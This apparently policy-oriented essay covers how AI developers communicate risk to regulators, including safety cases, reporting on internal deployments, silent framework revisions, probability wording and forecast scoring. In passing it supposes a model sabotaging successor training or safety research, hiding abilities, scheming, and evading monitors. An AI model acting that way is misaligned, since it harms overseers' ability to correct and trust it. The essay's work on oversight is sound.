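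The argument in the example relies on a safeguard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe two other common arguments: that a model lacks the dangerous ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt harm. A test result can support or undermine one of these arguments and be irrelevant to another. For example, a high score on a hacking test refutes the argument that the model cannot hack, but does not affect the argument that the company's monitoring would catch a hacking attempt.

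The EU's Model Report is close to a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. The developer's justification contains the claim and the argument, the test results are the evidence, and the conditions under which the justification would fail are the defeaters the developer has identified. California's report must summarize the evidence but need not include an argument.

### The Nimrod objection

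Safety cases can become paperwork that supports a decision someone has already made. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this.

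AI developers face a similar temptation to start from the conclusion that their next model is safe when they have announced a release date and seen no disaster from previous models. A long document with diagrams and hundreds of references may impress an overseer more than a short, honest one.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, with more of the work done by the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. The carelessness that spoiled the Nimrod case would also have spoiled a list of test results. Because the case recorded how each hazard had been treated, the inquiry could trace where the analysis went wrong.

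This is a good defence, but only of safety cases that somebody seriously tries to refute. Bringing in an outsider is not enough, since Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice on the Nimrod case. An overseer could ask which defeaters led the developer to change a safeguard, delay a release or narrow a claim. If none did, the developer probably wrote the case after making its decision.

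### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public, and some models are never released. A model that helps build its successor could insert weaknesses into code, distort safety research or corrupt the successor's training data. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California and the EU both require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies what the reports should contain.

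Charnock and colleagues begin by defining internal models more broadly than earlier papers, which counted a model as internal only if nobody outside the company could use it. They include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations or maintaining the company's core systems. This covers a publicly available model that also runs part of a training pipeline, where its mistakes could do more damage than in a chat with a customer.

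They then suggest questions in four areas:

- capabilities, including how the internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and how much of the company's internal computing they use;
- use, including which tasks the models do and whether they typically work without human direction for seconds, hours or days;
- safeguards, including how the company monitors the models and whether it has tried to get one past the monitors;
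- governance, including which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it reviews its own rules.

For developers unwilling to answer every question, the paper identifies four as the most useful for the least burden. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models? Which safeguards are in place? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

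The answer to the last question should include a number that an overseer can follow over time. If the share fell from 90% to 30% between two quarterly reports, the overseer would know that human checks were weakening, without the company revealing any code. The answer should also describe the method, because a company could keep the number high by counting a quick glance as a review.

Some of the answers are too sensitive to publish. Competitors who learn of a sudden increase in computing power for internal research could infer that a company has a new model and speed up their own work. Details of a monitoring system could help a model or an attacker evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a general public report and a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had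 allowed 24 hours for stress tests of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before using the model widely inside the company.

Internal models change continuously, so there is no release date to prompt a report. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They base their definition of "significant" on a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Under that proposal, a developer would publish a safety case for internal use and update it whenever an event invalidated it. The length of the update would depend on how much the risk or the model's abilities had grown. After a quarter with little change, the developer could mostly reaffirm the earlier case, but a large jump in ability would require a full new report. Charnock and colleagues would also count any new privileged use as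 significant, even if the developer thinks the existing case covers it.

This kind of trigger works only if the developer notices and admits that its own safety case no longer holds. The 90-day limit is a useful backstop because an overseer can tell when a report is late without knowing anything about the model.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. This seems optimistic for confidential summaries. The researchers who follow a company most closely are the most likely to notice a contradiction, and in California they will never see these summaries.

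### How specific the frameworks are

The value of a developer's report that a model is below its threshold for concern depends on how clearly the developer defined that threshold. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices that others in the group already use.

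For someone reading a safety report, the wording of the companies' frameworks matters more than their scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies often wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

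The percentages should be read with some caution because the researchers scored what companies had written, not what they did, and the scoring involved judgement. They also compared a young industry with much older ones, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

California's law gives companies a reason to stay vague. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to pause when a model passes a specific test, but it can hardly be in breach if it said only that it "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York requires a framework that explains matters "in detail", which discourages vagueness, but nobody knows yet how strictly the state will interpret that requirement.

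### Why the standard must be traceable

Suppose a developer reports in January that a model is below its risk threshold, raises the threshold in April, and reports in July that the next model is below it too. Both reports are accurate, but a reader unaware of the change will probably conclude, wrongly, that the risk has stayed acceptable by the same standard.

Google DeepMind has changed one of its thresholds. Its framework once described a level at which AI would substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The example comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how much outsiders can learn about such changes from what companies say about them.

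A safety report should give the version and date of the framework it applies, and list any changes since the last report that affect the conclusion. An overseer also needs its own copy of each version, because a version number may not be enough to identify the text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a different text under the same label or at the same address, and two of those changes were material.

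### The silent revision study

Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' explanations of each revision. The main analysis covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Each of its 710 entries either tracks one commitment from the old version to the new or records one that the new version added. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence.

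For each material change, the study asks what someone would learn from the company's explanation alone. The explanation might identify the change and its direction, or mention only the general subject, or leave it out altogether. Two rates follow:

strict rate = (changes left out + changes mentioned only in general terms) / all material changes

lenient rate = changes left out / all material changes

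The eight pairs that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. The companies left out 118 of these changes and mentioned another 134 only in general terms. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out, is 30%, and the strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64%. The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no explanations.

These rates depend on the unit counted. If a company splits one paragraph into three commitments and announces the change in one general sentence, the strict measure counts three silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

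Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. When the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to a little under half of all material changes, so the study does not show that frameworks as a whole became 75% weaker. But the companies described strengthenings more fully than weakenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write these explanations may just be keener to describe what they have added.

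Language models did most of the coding, and no human repeated it independently. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu then decided the uncertain and disputed cases, and further runs by Claude models served as checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. Two of the checking models agreed well with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. The strict rate depends on whether a company fully announced a change or only mentioned its subject, and on that question their agreement with Zhu was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On a sample of 50 entries, however, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, only a few points below the 58% under Zhu's coding. An independent human check could still change the rate by more, because all the coders used a codebook that Zhu wrote.

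### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

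Anthropic was open about loosening its voluntary commitments. Its announcement explained the reasons at length, and the press covered the change at once. But the announcement did not include a redline, the marked-up comparison that the company has published for five other revisions. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the new version. The announcement left out 27 of them and mentioned another 31 only in general terms.

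The announcement did not mention, for example, that Anthropic had removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and the announcement did not point readers there. The move did not necessarily weaken those commitments, and could even have made them easier to enforce if that document is the one California applies. But an overseer who relied on the announcement would have known about the pause and might reasonably have assumed that the audit commitments had disappeared, or not noticed them.

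Current law does not fix this. After a material change, California requires the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU requires a changelog explaining "how and why" the framework has changed, but a general explanation could satisfy both requirements. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate was 60% for revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those after, but there are too few revisions to judge the law's effect.

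Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline comparing the old and new versions does part of this with almost no effort. When he traced a later, smaller revision of Anthropic's framework, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written explanations alone omitted two by the strict measure. But a redline of a complete rewrite marks nearly everything, and the reader still has to work out which edits matter. An overseer would do best with both a redline and a list.

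The AI Office can compare versions itself without waiting for new rules, because signatories already send it every version in full. Anthropic's compliance document includes a changelog covering four versions, but the public cannot check it against the texts because the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them.

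## How to state confidence and doubt

An overseer may not know what a developer has concluded, even if the developer keeps its threshold fixed and publishes every redline. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly describe catastrophic risk in phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "very low". An overseer can judge such a phrase by asking what it commits the company to and what observation would prove the claim wrong.

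### OpenAI's wording on Astra

OpenAI changed its description of Astra twice in 25 days. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. By 18 August, it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it wrote that it believed Astra did meet the threshold, and added a separate judgement about the safeguards.

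| Date | OpenAI's wording | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" Critical capability | Proof that OpenAI already had evidence ruling it out |
| 18 August | "may meet" the threshold | Much the same |
| 1 September | "now believe Astra meets" the threshold | Astra repeatedly failing against well-protected systems, even with the right tools |
| 1 September | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Unclear, because OpenAI did not say how much risk is too much |

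"Cannot rule out" describes the company's evidence, not the model. OpenAI could honestly have written it whether it thought the chance was 2% or 90%, and the statement would still have been true if Astra had turned out to be well below the threshold. The company's actions, which an overseer with access could check, were more informative. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

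By 1 September OpenAI had made a claim that could be proved wrong and described its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, during which Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. The threshold refers to "many" such systems without giving a number, so OpenAI still had to use some judgement, but a mistake would at least have led to too much caution.

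The claim about safeguards matters more for the release, and it is the hardest to contradict. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around the model's cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release. Even a serious attack with Astra's help would not clearly refute "sufficiently minimize", because OpenAI never said how likely it thought such an attack was.

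### "Very low" and "low" at Anthropic

Anthropic rates risk with a few words that it can rank but has not tied to probabilities. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic called the risk of harmful autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible". It used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 kept the "very low" label for alignment risk, meaning the risk of very harmful outcomes from a model's own misaligned actions, even though Anthropic judged this risk to be higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

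The labels are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary and "very low" in a later section. If each label had come with a probability, a reader could have told which one was wrong.

Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, the company changed its rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives a more specific explanation, saying that the new rating reflects "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

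An overseer could take this to mean either that Anthropic thinks its models are more dangerous than it had believed, which calls for stronger safeguards, or that it thinks its evidence is weaker, which calls for better tests.

Both can raise the overall probability of harm, because a small chance that the analysis is wrong can outweigh the risk it estimates, as in Strigini's airliner example. If an incident reduces a company's confidence in its analysis from 99% to 90%, the chance that the analysis is wrong rises tenfold, and the overall risk can rise almost as much. Moving from "very low" to "low" is a reasonable response to that kind of doubt, but the overseer can't tell from one word that doubt was the reason for the change.

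A risk rating of "low" is hard to disprove. Even a catastrophe would not strictly disprove it, because unlikely things sometimes happen, so in practice outsiders can only challenge the reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. The evaluator METR examined that rating in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, after seeing some non-public material, and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported it. METR's finding means that a reader of the report had too little reason to believe the risk was very low, not that the risk was high.

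Some of Anthropic's claims are easier to test. It concluded that Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. An overseer with access to the company's internal measures could check this, but the public can't, because Anthropic publishes only some of them, for competitive reasons.

### Two public scales for likelihood

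Intelligence analysts and climate scientists also have to report uncertain conclusions to governments, and both groups have agreed on definitions of the words they use to express uncertainty. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the analysts' scale in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (ICD 203, 2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' (2010) guidance note for its authors.

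| ICD 203 term | Probability | IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

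The same words can mean different things on the two scales. An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it only "unlikely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an author who writes "likely" may still think the probability is 95%. A developer that adopts either scale therefore has to say which one.

The IPCC and ICD 203 both separate likelihood, the chance that something happens, from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. IPCC authors choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, based on the strength and agreement of the evidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It also tells analysts to explain where their uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, to name developments that would change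 it.

Anthropic could have used this distinction in August by writing, for example, "We still think a catastrophe from this cause is exceptionally unlikely. Our confidence has fallen from medium to low, because recent incidents showed that our tests can miss this kind of behaviour." An overseer would then have known to ask about the tests.

Neither scale is fine enough at the low end for catastrophic risks. ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%, and the IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for both a 1-in-200 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance. A regulator might accept a 1-in-a-million chance of a disaster that could kill thousands of people, but not a 1-in-200 chance. Developers would need to add steps at the bottom of the scale, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or state the probability as a number.

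### What experiments show about words and numbers

Readers misunderstand verbal probabilities even when a report defines them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some readers could look up the official definitions, while others saw the numerical range in the sentence. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

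*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same pattern in 25 samples of people across 24 countries and 17 languages. The practical advice is to write "very unlikely (less than 10%)" every time, instead of defining the term once in a glossary. This is in developers' own interest because readers may otherwise think a small risk is larger than the company means.

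Stating probabilities in words also loses information that forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics and replaced each number with the midpoint of a verbal category, as if the forecaster had used only words. With the seven categories that intelligence analysts use, the forecasts became slightly less accurate on average. The loss was larger with fewer categories, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

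Companies may worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as migration, either on its own, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was verbal.

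The finding about verbal terms probably applies to AI risk better than the others, because AI companies use even vaguer terms than the IPCC does. But the readers in those experiments were members of the public. A regulator's technical staff may understand the terms better, or can ask the company what they mean.

The forecasting result is harder to apply because the tournament's questions had answers that soon became public, and few concerned events as rare as a catastrophe. If a developer believes a risk is 0.1% and reports it as "almost no chance", a reader who takes the midpoint of the ICD 203 range will assume 3%, which is 30 times too high. That error would barely change an accuracy score averaged over many ordinary questions, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to allow a release.

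The trust experiments apply least well to AI developers. A statistics office that gives a range for migration has no product to sell, and nobody dies if the true figure is at the top of the range. People may react differently to a company that puts a 1% chance on its own product causing a disaster. The experiments weaken the general claim that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but they don't justify promising a developer that candour will do it no harm.

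### The case against numbers

Companies rarely give probabilities for catastrophe, and none gave one at a New York City Council hearing on AI risk in October. A respectable argument for withholding them is that nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen, so a figure such as 0.3% would be a guess that looks like a measurement. Anthropic scores Opus 5 at 162.1 on its index of general capability, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Results from 40 benchmarks support that score, but Anthropic has no comparable data on disasters.

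This objection is a good one against a single precise number but much weaker against a range, because a company that calls a risk "very low" must already have some idea of its size. If the evidence supports only a range from 0.01% to 10%, the developer should report that range. Some readers will find it useless, but it shows them that the evidence cannot distinguish a small risk from an unacceptable one, which "very low" would have hidden.

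Verbal ratings of risk are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August risk report divides the risk from misalignment into several factors and rates most of them with words such as "low" or "somewhat low". If "low" means 10%, two such factors multiply to 1%. If it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%, which is 100 times smaller. The company's reasoning may be sound, but a reader can't calculate the combined risk from these ratings.

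When even a range seems too speculative, developers can explain why they are unsure. Anthropic did this well when it tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of concern, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had become too good for the test to measure further differences, and because the test used simulated targets instead of real people. A regulator can use this explanation to decide which test to ask for next.

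Developers can also make conditional statements. A developer that can't say how likely a model is to be hiding an ability may still be able to say how much worse the risk would be if the model were hiding one. It can then argue separately about whether that condition holds, and the regulator can use a different probability for it.

A company can still choose an estimate to suit a decision it has already made, whether it writes "0.1%" or "very low". But the number is preferable because other people can compare it with earlier estimates and ask how the company arrived at it. For more common events, they can also check over time whether the estimates were right.

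### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In the spring of 2009, months of small tremors had frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. A government commission of experts met there on 31 March. One seismologist said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out. The public heard a more comforting message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency. He had told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and had agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some of the dead later testified that their families had usually gone outside after a tremor, but had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance.

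In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge convicted them because he thought they had assessed the risk superficially and given the public misleading reassurance. Many scientists abroad believed that the court had punished the seven for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, but the judge had rejected that idea.

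An appeals court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It attributed the reassurance to De Bernardinis, an official who had told people that they were safe. The court upheld his conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later. The courts therefore did not make scientists criminally liable for an uncertain forecast that turned out badly.

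AI companies operate under different laws, so the case is a poor guide to their liability. But the same thing can easily happen when a technical team writes "unlikely, but we cannot rule it out" and an executive or press officer turns it into "safe". The developer can reduce that risk by writing one version of the judgement for everyone to use.

### Rewriting "we believe the model is safe to deploy"

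That sentence leaves out what the model is safe from, who will use it, how sure the company is and how long the judgement will last. Outside reviewers find the same gaps in much more careful documents. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that one of its models could not cause "severe harm" through scheming, but did not define the term there. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release.

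Here is a version that an overseer could use. The model and all the figures are invented, and the definition of catastrophe is close to California's.

| Part | Reported judgement |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | We will release version 2.1 through our own service on 1 March, with the cybersecurity filter on. This judgement covers attacks by users that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover stolen copies of the model or harmful actions that no user requested. |
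| Probability | We put the chance that the release leads to such an attack within six months at about 0.3% to 2%. |
| Confidence | Low. We have good evidence about the filter, but little about how many capable groups will try to misuse the model. |
| Basis | Twenty specialists spent 500 hours attacking the filter from single accounts, and none got through. We estimated the number of likely attackers from past misuse of our models. |
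| Strongest doubt | Attackers could split a task across several accounts. We think it 80% likely that our system would link those accounts. If it does not, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% to 4%. |
| Dissent | Two of our nine reviewers think it only 50% likely that the system would link the accounts. They wanted to delay the release until we had tested this. |
| Expiry | 1 September, or earlier if we change the model, its tools or the filter. |
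| What would reverse it | We will suspend access if anyone gets a working attack on a well-protected system past the filter, or if we find that the filter was not running on part of our traffic. |

The probability comes from three estimates. The developer thinks there is a 10–20% chance that a capable group will try such an attack within six months. If one does, it has a 5–20% chance of getting past the filter, and then a 20–25% chance of causing that much harm. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives 1%:

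0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.01

Those figures assume that the system links the attackers' accounts. If it doesn't, the chance of getting past the filter rises to 50–80%, and the final result to 1–4%. Weighting the first case at 80% and the second at 20% gives a range of about 0.3% to 1.6%. The developer rounds the upper end to 2% because the inputs are rough. The dissenters weight each case at 50%, which gives a range of about 0.6% to 2.5%.

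An overseer may well think that even 0.3% is too high for a disaster on this scale. The overseer can also see that testing the account-linking system before 1 March would settle most of the disagreement inside the company. An overseer told only that the company believed the model was safe would have no reason to ask for that test.

The judgement has an expiry date because developers keep changing the facts behind it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case pointed out that it relied on the model lacking abilities, such as awareness of its own situation, that make AI products more useful. The company was therefore likely to build the abilities that would undermine its argument. The reviewers wanted the company to explain how long the safety case would remain valid and what behaviour would show that it no longer was.

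The last row matters because safeguards can fail without anyone attacking them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. If a developer has said that its judgement depends on the filter covering every chat, someone has to keep checking that it does, and the developer must reconsider the release if there is a gap, even if no one has misused the model.

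## Forecasts and how to score them

An overseer can question how a developer arrived at a 0.3% to 2% chance of a catastrophic attack, but can't tell from one release whether the figure was right. If no attack follows, that is consistent with an estimate of either 0.3% or 10%. With a long series of forecasts, the overseer can compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers for one kind of forecast, but it doesn't assign anyone to score it.

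### The EU's forecasting duty

Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires developers to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that goes beyond the highest risk tier their current models have reached. Each developer's framework sets these tiers for each major risk, mostly according to what a model can do. Developers must justify the estimate and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other developers.

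The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. That chapter concerns only the few signatories with the most advanced models.

The measure covers any model the developer will "have", so on a plain reading it includes models in internal use as well as released ones. This makes the forecast more useful, because the AI Office could learn of a coming jump in ability before the public sees a product. Each new version of the framework carries a version number, a date and a changelog, so the AI Office also gets a dated record.

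Other parts of the wording are looser. A range such as "6 to 18 months" satisfies the measure even if the developer doesn't say how likely the range is to be right. The duty applies only to risks for which the developer has defined tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its EU framework, gives none for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area. Under the Code's preamble, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change", so a developer that misses its estimate has not broken a promise.

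A developer can also run out of tiers. OpenAI's summary defines three tiers for cyber offence, and the third closely matches the Critical level that GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026. If Astra is in the third tier, OpenAI has to define a fourth before it can estimate when a model will exceed the third. The Code requires at least one tier that no model has reached, but a developer that defines the next tier just after reaching the last one can set it wherever it likes.

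### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree, after the deadline, on whether the event happened. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers who follow the Code, comes close to meeting this standard. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a stated number of months, the dates by which the developer thinks the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the reasons for these estimates. It also defines a sample cyber tier by a test result. The right-hand column below uses that definition, with invented dates and figures.

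| Part | Hard to check | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Much stronger cyber abilities" | One of our models solves, at least half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours |
| Date | "In the near future" | By 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | "Plausible" | 40% |
| Resolution source | "Our assessment" | A named outside evaluator, using a set of challenges fixed in advance |
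| Record | An executive's recollection | Lodged with the AI Office on 4 January 2027 |

Public forecasting sites have used this format for years. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) asked whether the Commission would designate a model as having systemic risk by 31 December 2025. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 35%, and the question closed to new predictions on 19 November, six weeks before the deadline. Even this question needs a definition of "designate", because developers also notify the Commission about their own models.

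Definitions matter even more when the developer decides whether the event has happened. OpenAI's summary describes that decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Suppose OpenAI had forecast in the spring of 2026 that it would have a Critical model by 31 August. On 7 August it could not rule out that Astra was one, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was. The forecast would have come true if being unable to rule it out was enough, but missed by a day if OpenAI had to reach a conclusion. A resolution source outside the company would avoid most such disputes, provided the developer also specifies whether the deadline applies to the model's existence, the test or the announcement.

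### The Brier score

The Brier score is the most common way to grade forecasts of events that either happen or don't. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. On the Metaculus question, a forecast of 35% would score 0.4225 if the Commission designated a model in time and 0.1225 if it did not.

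Suppose a developer believes that the chance of an event is q but reports p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The developer can't change q(1 − q), which reflects real uncertainty about the event. Misreporting adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, and this term is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

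If the developer believes the probability is 30% and reports 30%, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If it reports 10% instead, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25.

Proper scores also reward forecasters for telling cases apart, which calibration alone does not measure. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose 30 of 100 new models pass a risk tier. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 60% for 40 of the models, 24 of which pass, and 10% for the other 60, 6 of which pass. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.15, and is much more useful to an overseer deciding which models to examine.

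Timelines need one more step. An overseer can turn them into yes-or-no forecasts by asking for the chance that a model will pass the tier by each of several fixed dates. In this invented example, the model passes in month 10:

| | By month 6 | By month 12 | By month 24 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.11 |
| Developer B's forecast | 2% | 10% | 40% | 0.39 |
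| Outcome | No | Yes | Yes | |

B did better on the first date and much worse on the other two. All three answers depend on when the same event happens, so the overseer should count them as one test of each developer's judgement.

### Rare disasters

The Brier score barely penalizes a developer for understating a small risk. If the developer believes the chance of a disaster is 1% but reports 0.1%, its expected penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. That is an increase of less than 1%, though an overseer would care a great deal about a tenfold error.

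The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but a stricter one. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who calls something impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

| Expected penalty when the true belief is 1% | Reports 1% | Reports 0.1% | Cost of understating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.00008 |
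| Logarithmic score | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.014 |

The two scores use different scales, so a fair comparison uses percentage increases. Understatement raises the expected logarithmic penalty by about 25% and the expected Brier score by 0.8%.

But these scores are averages over possible outcomes, and an overseer sees only the actual one. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no disaster, and the developer that said 0.1% gets the better score under both rules. If a developer makes ten such forecasts a year about unrelated risks, there is a 90% chance that none of the disasters happens that year. An overseer would need 69 forecasts to have an even chance of seeing one. Until a disaster happens, the developer that understates its risks has the better record, and an overseer who relies on the scores will trust the wrong developer.

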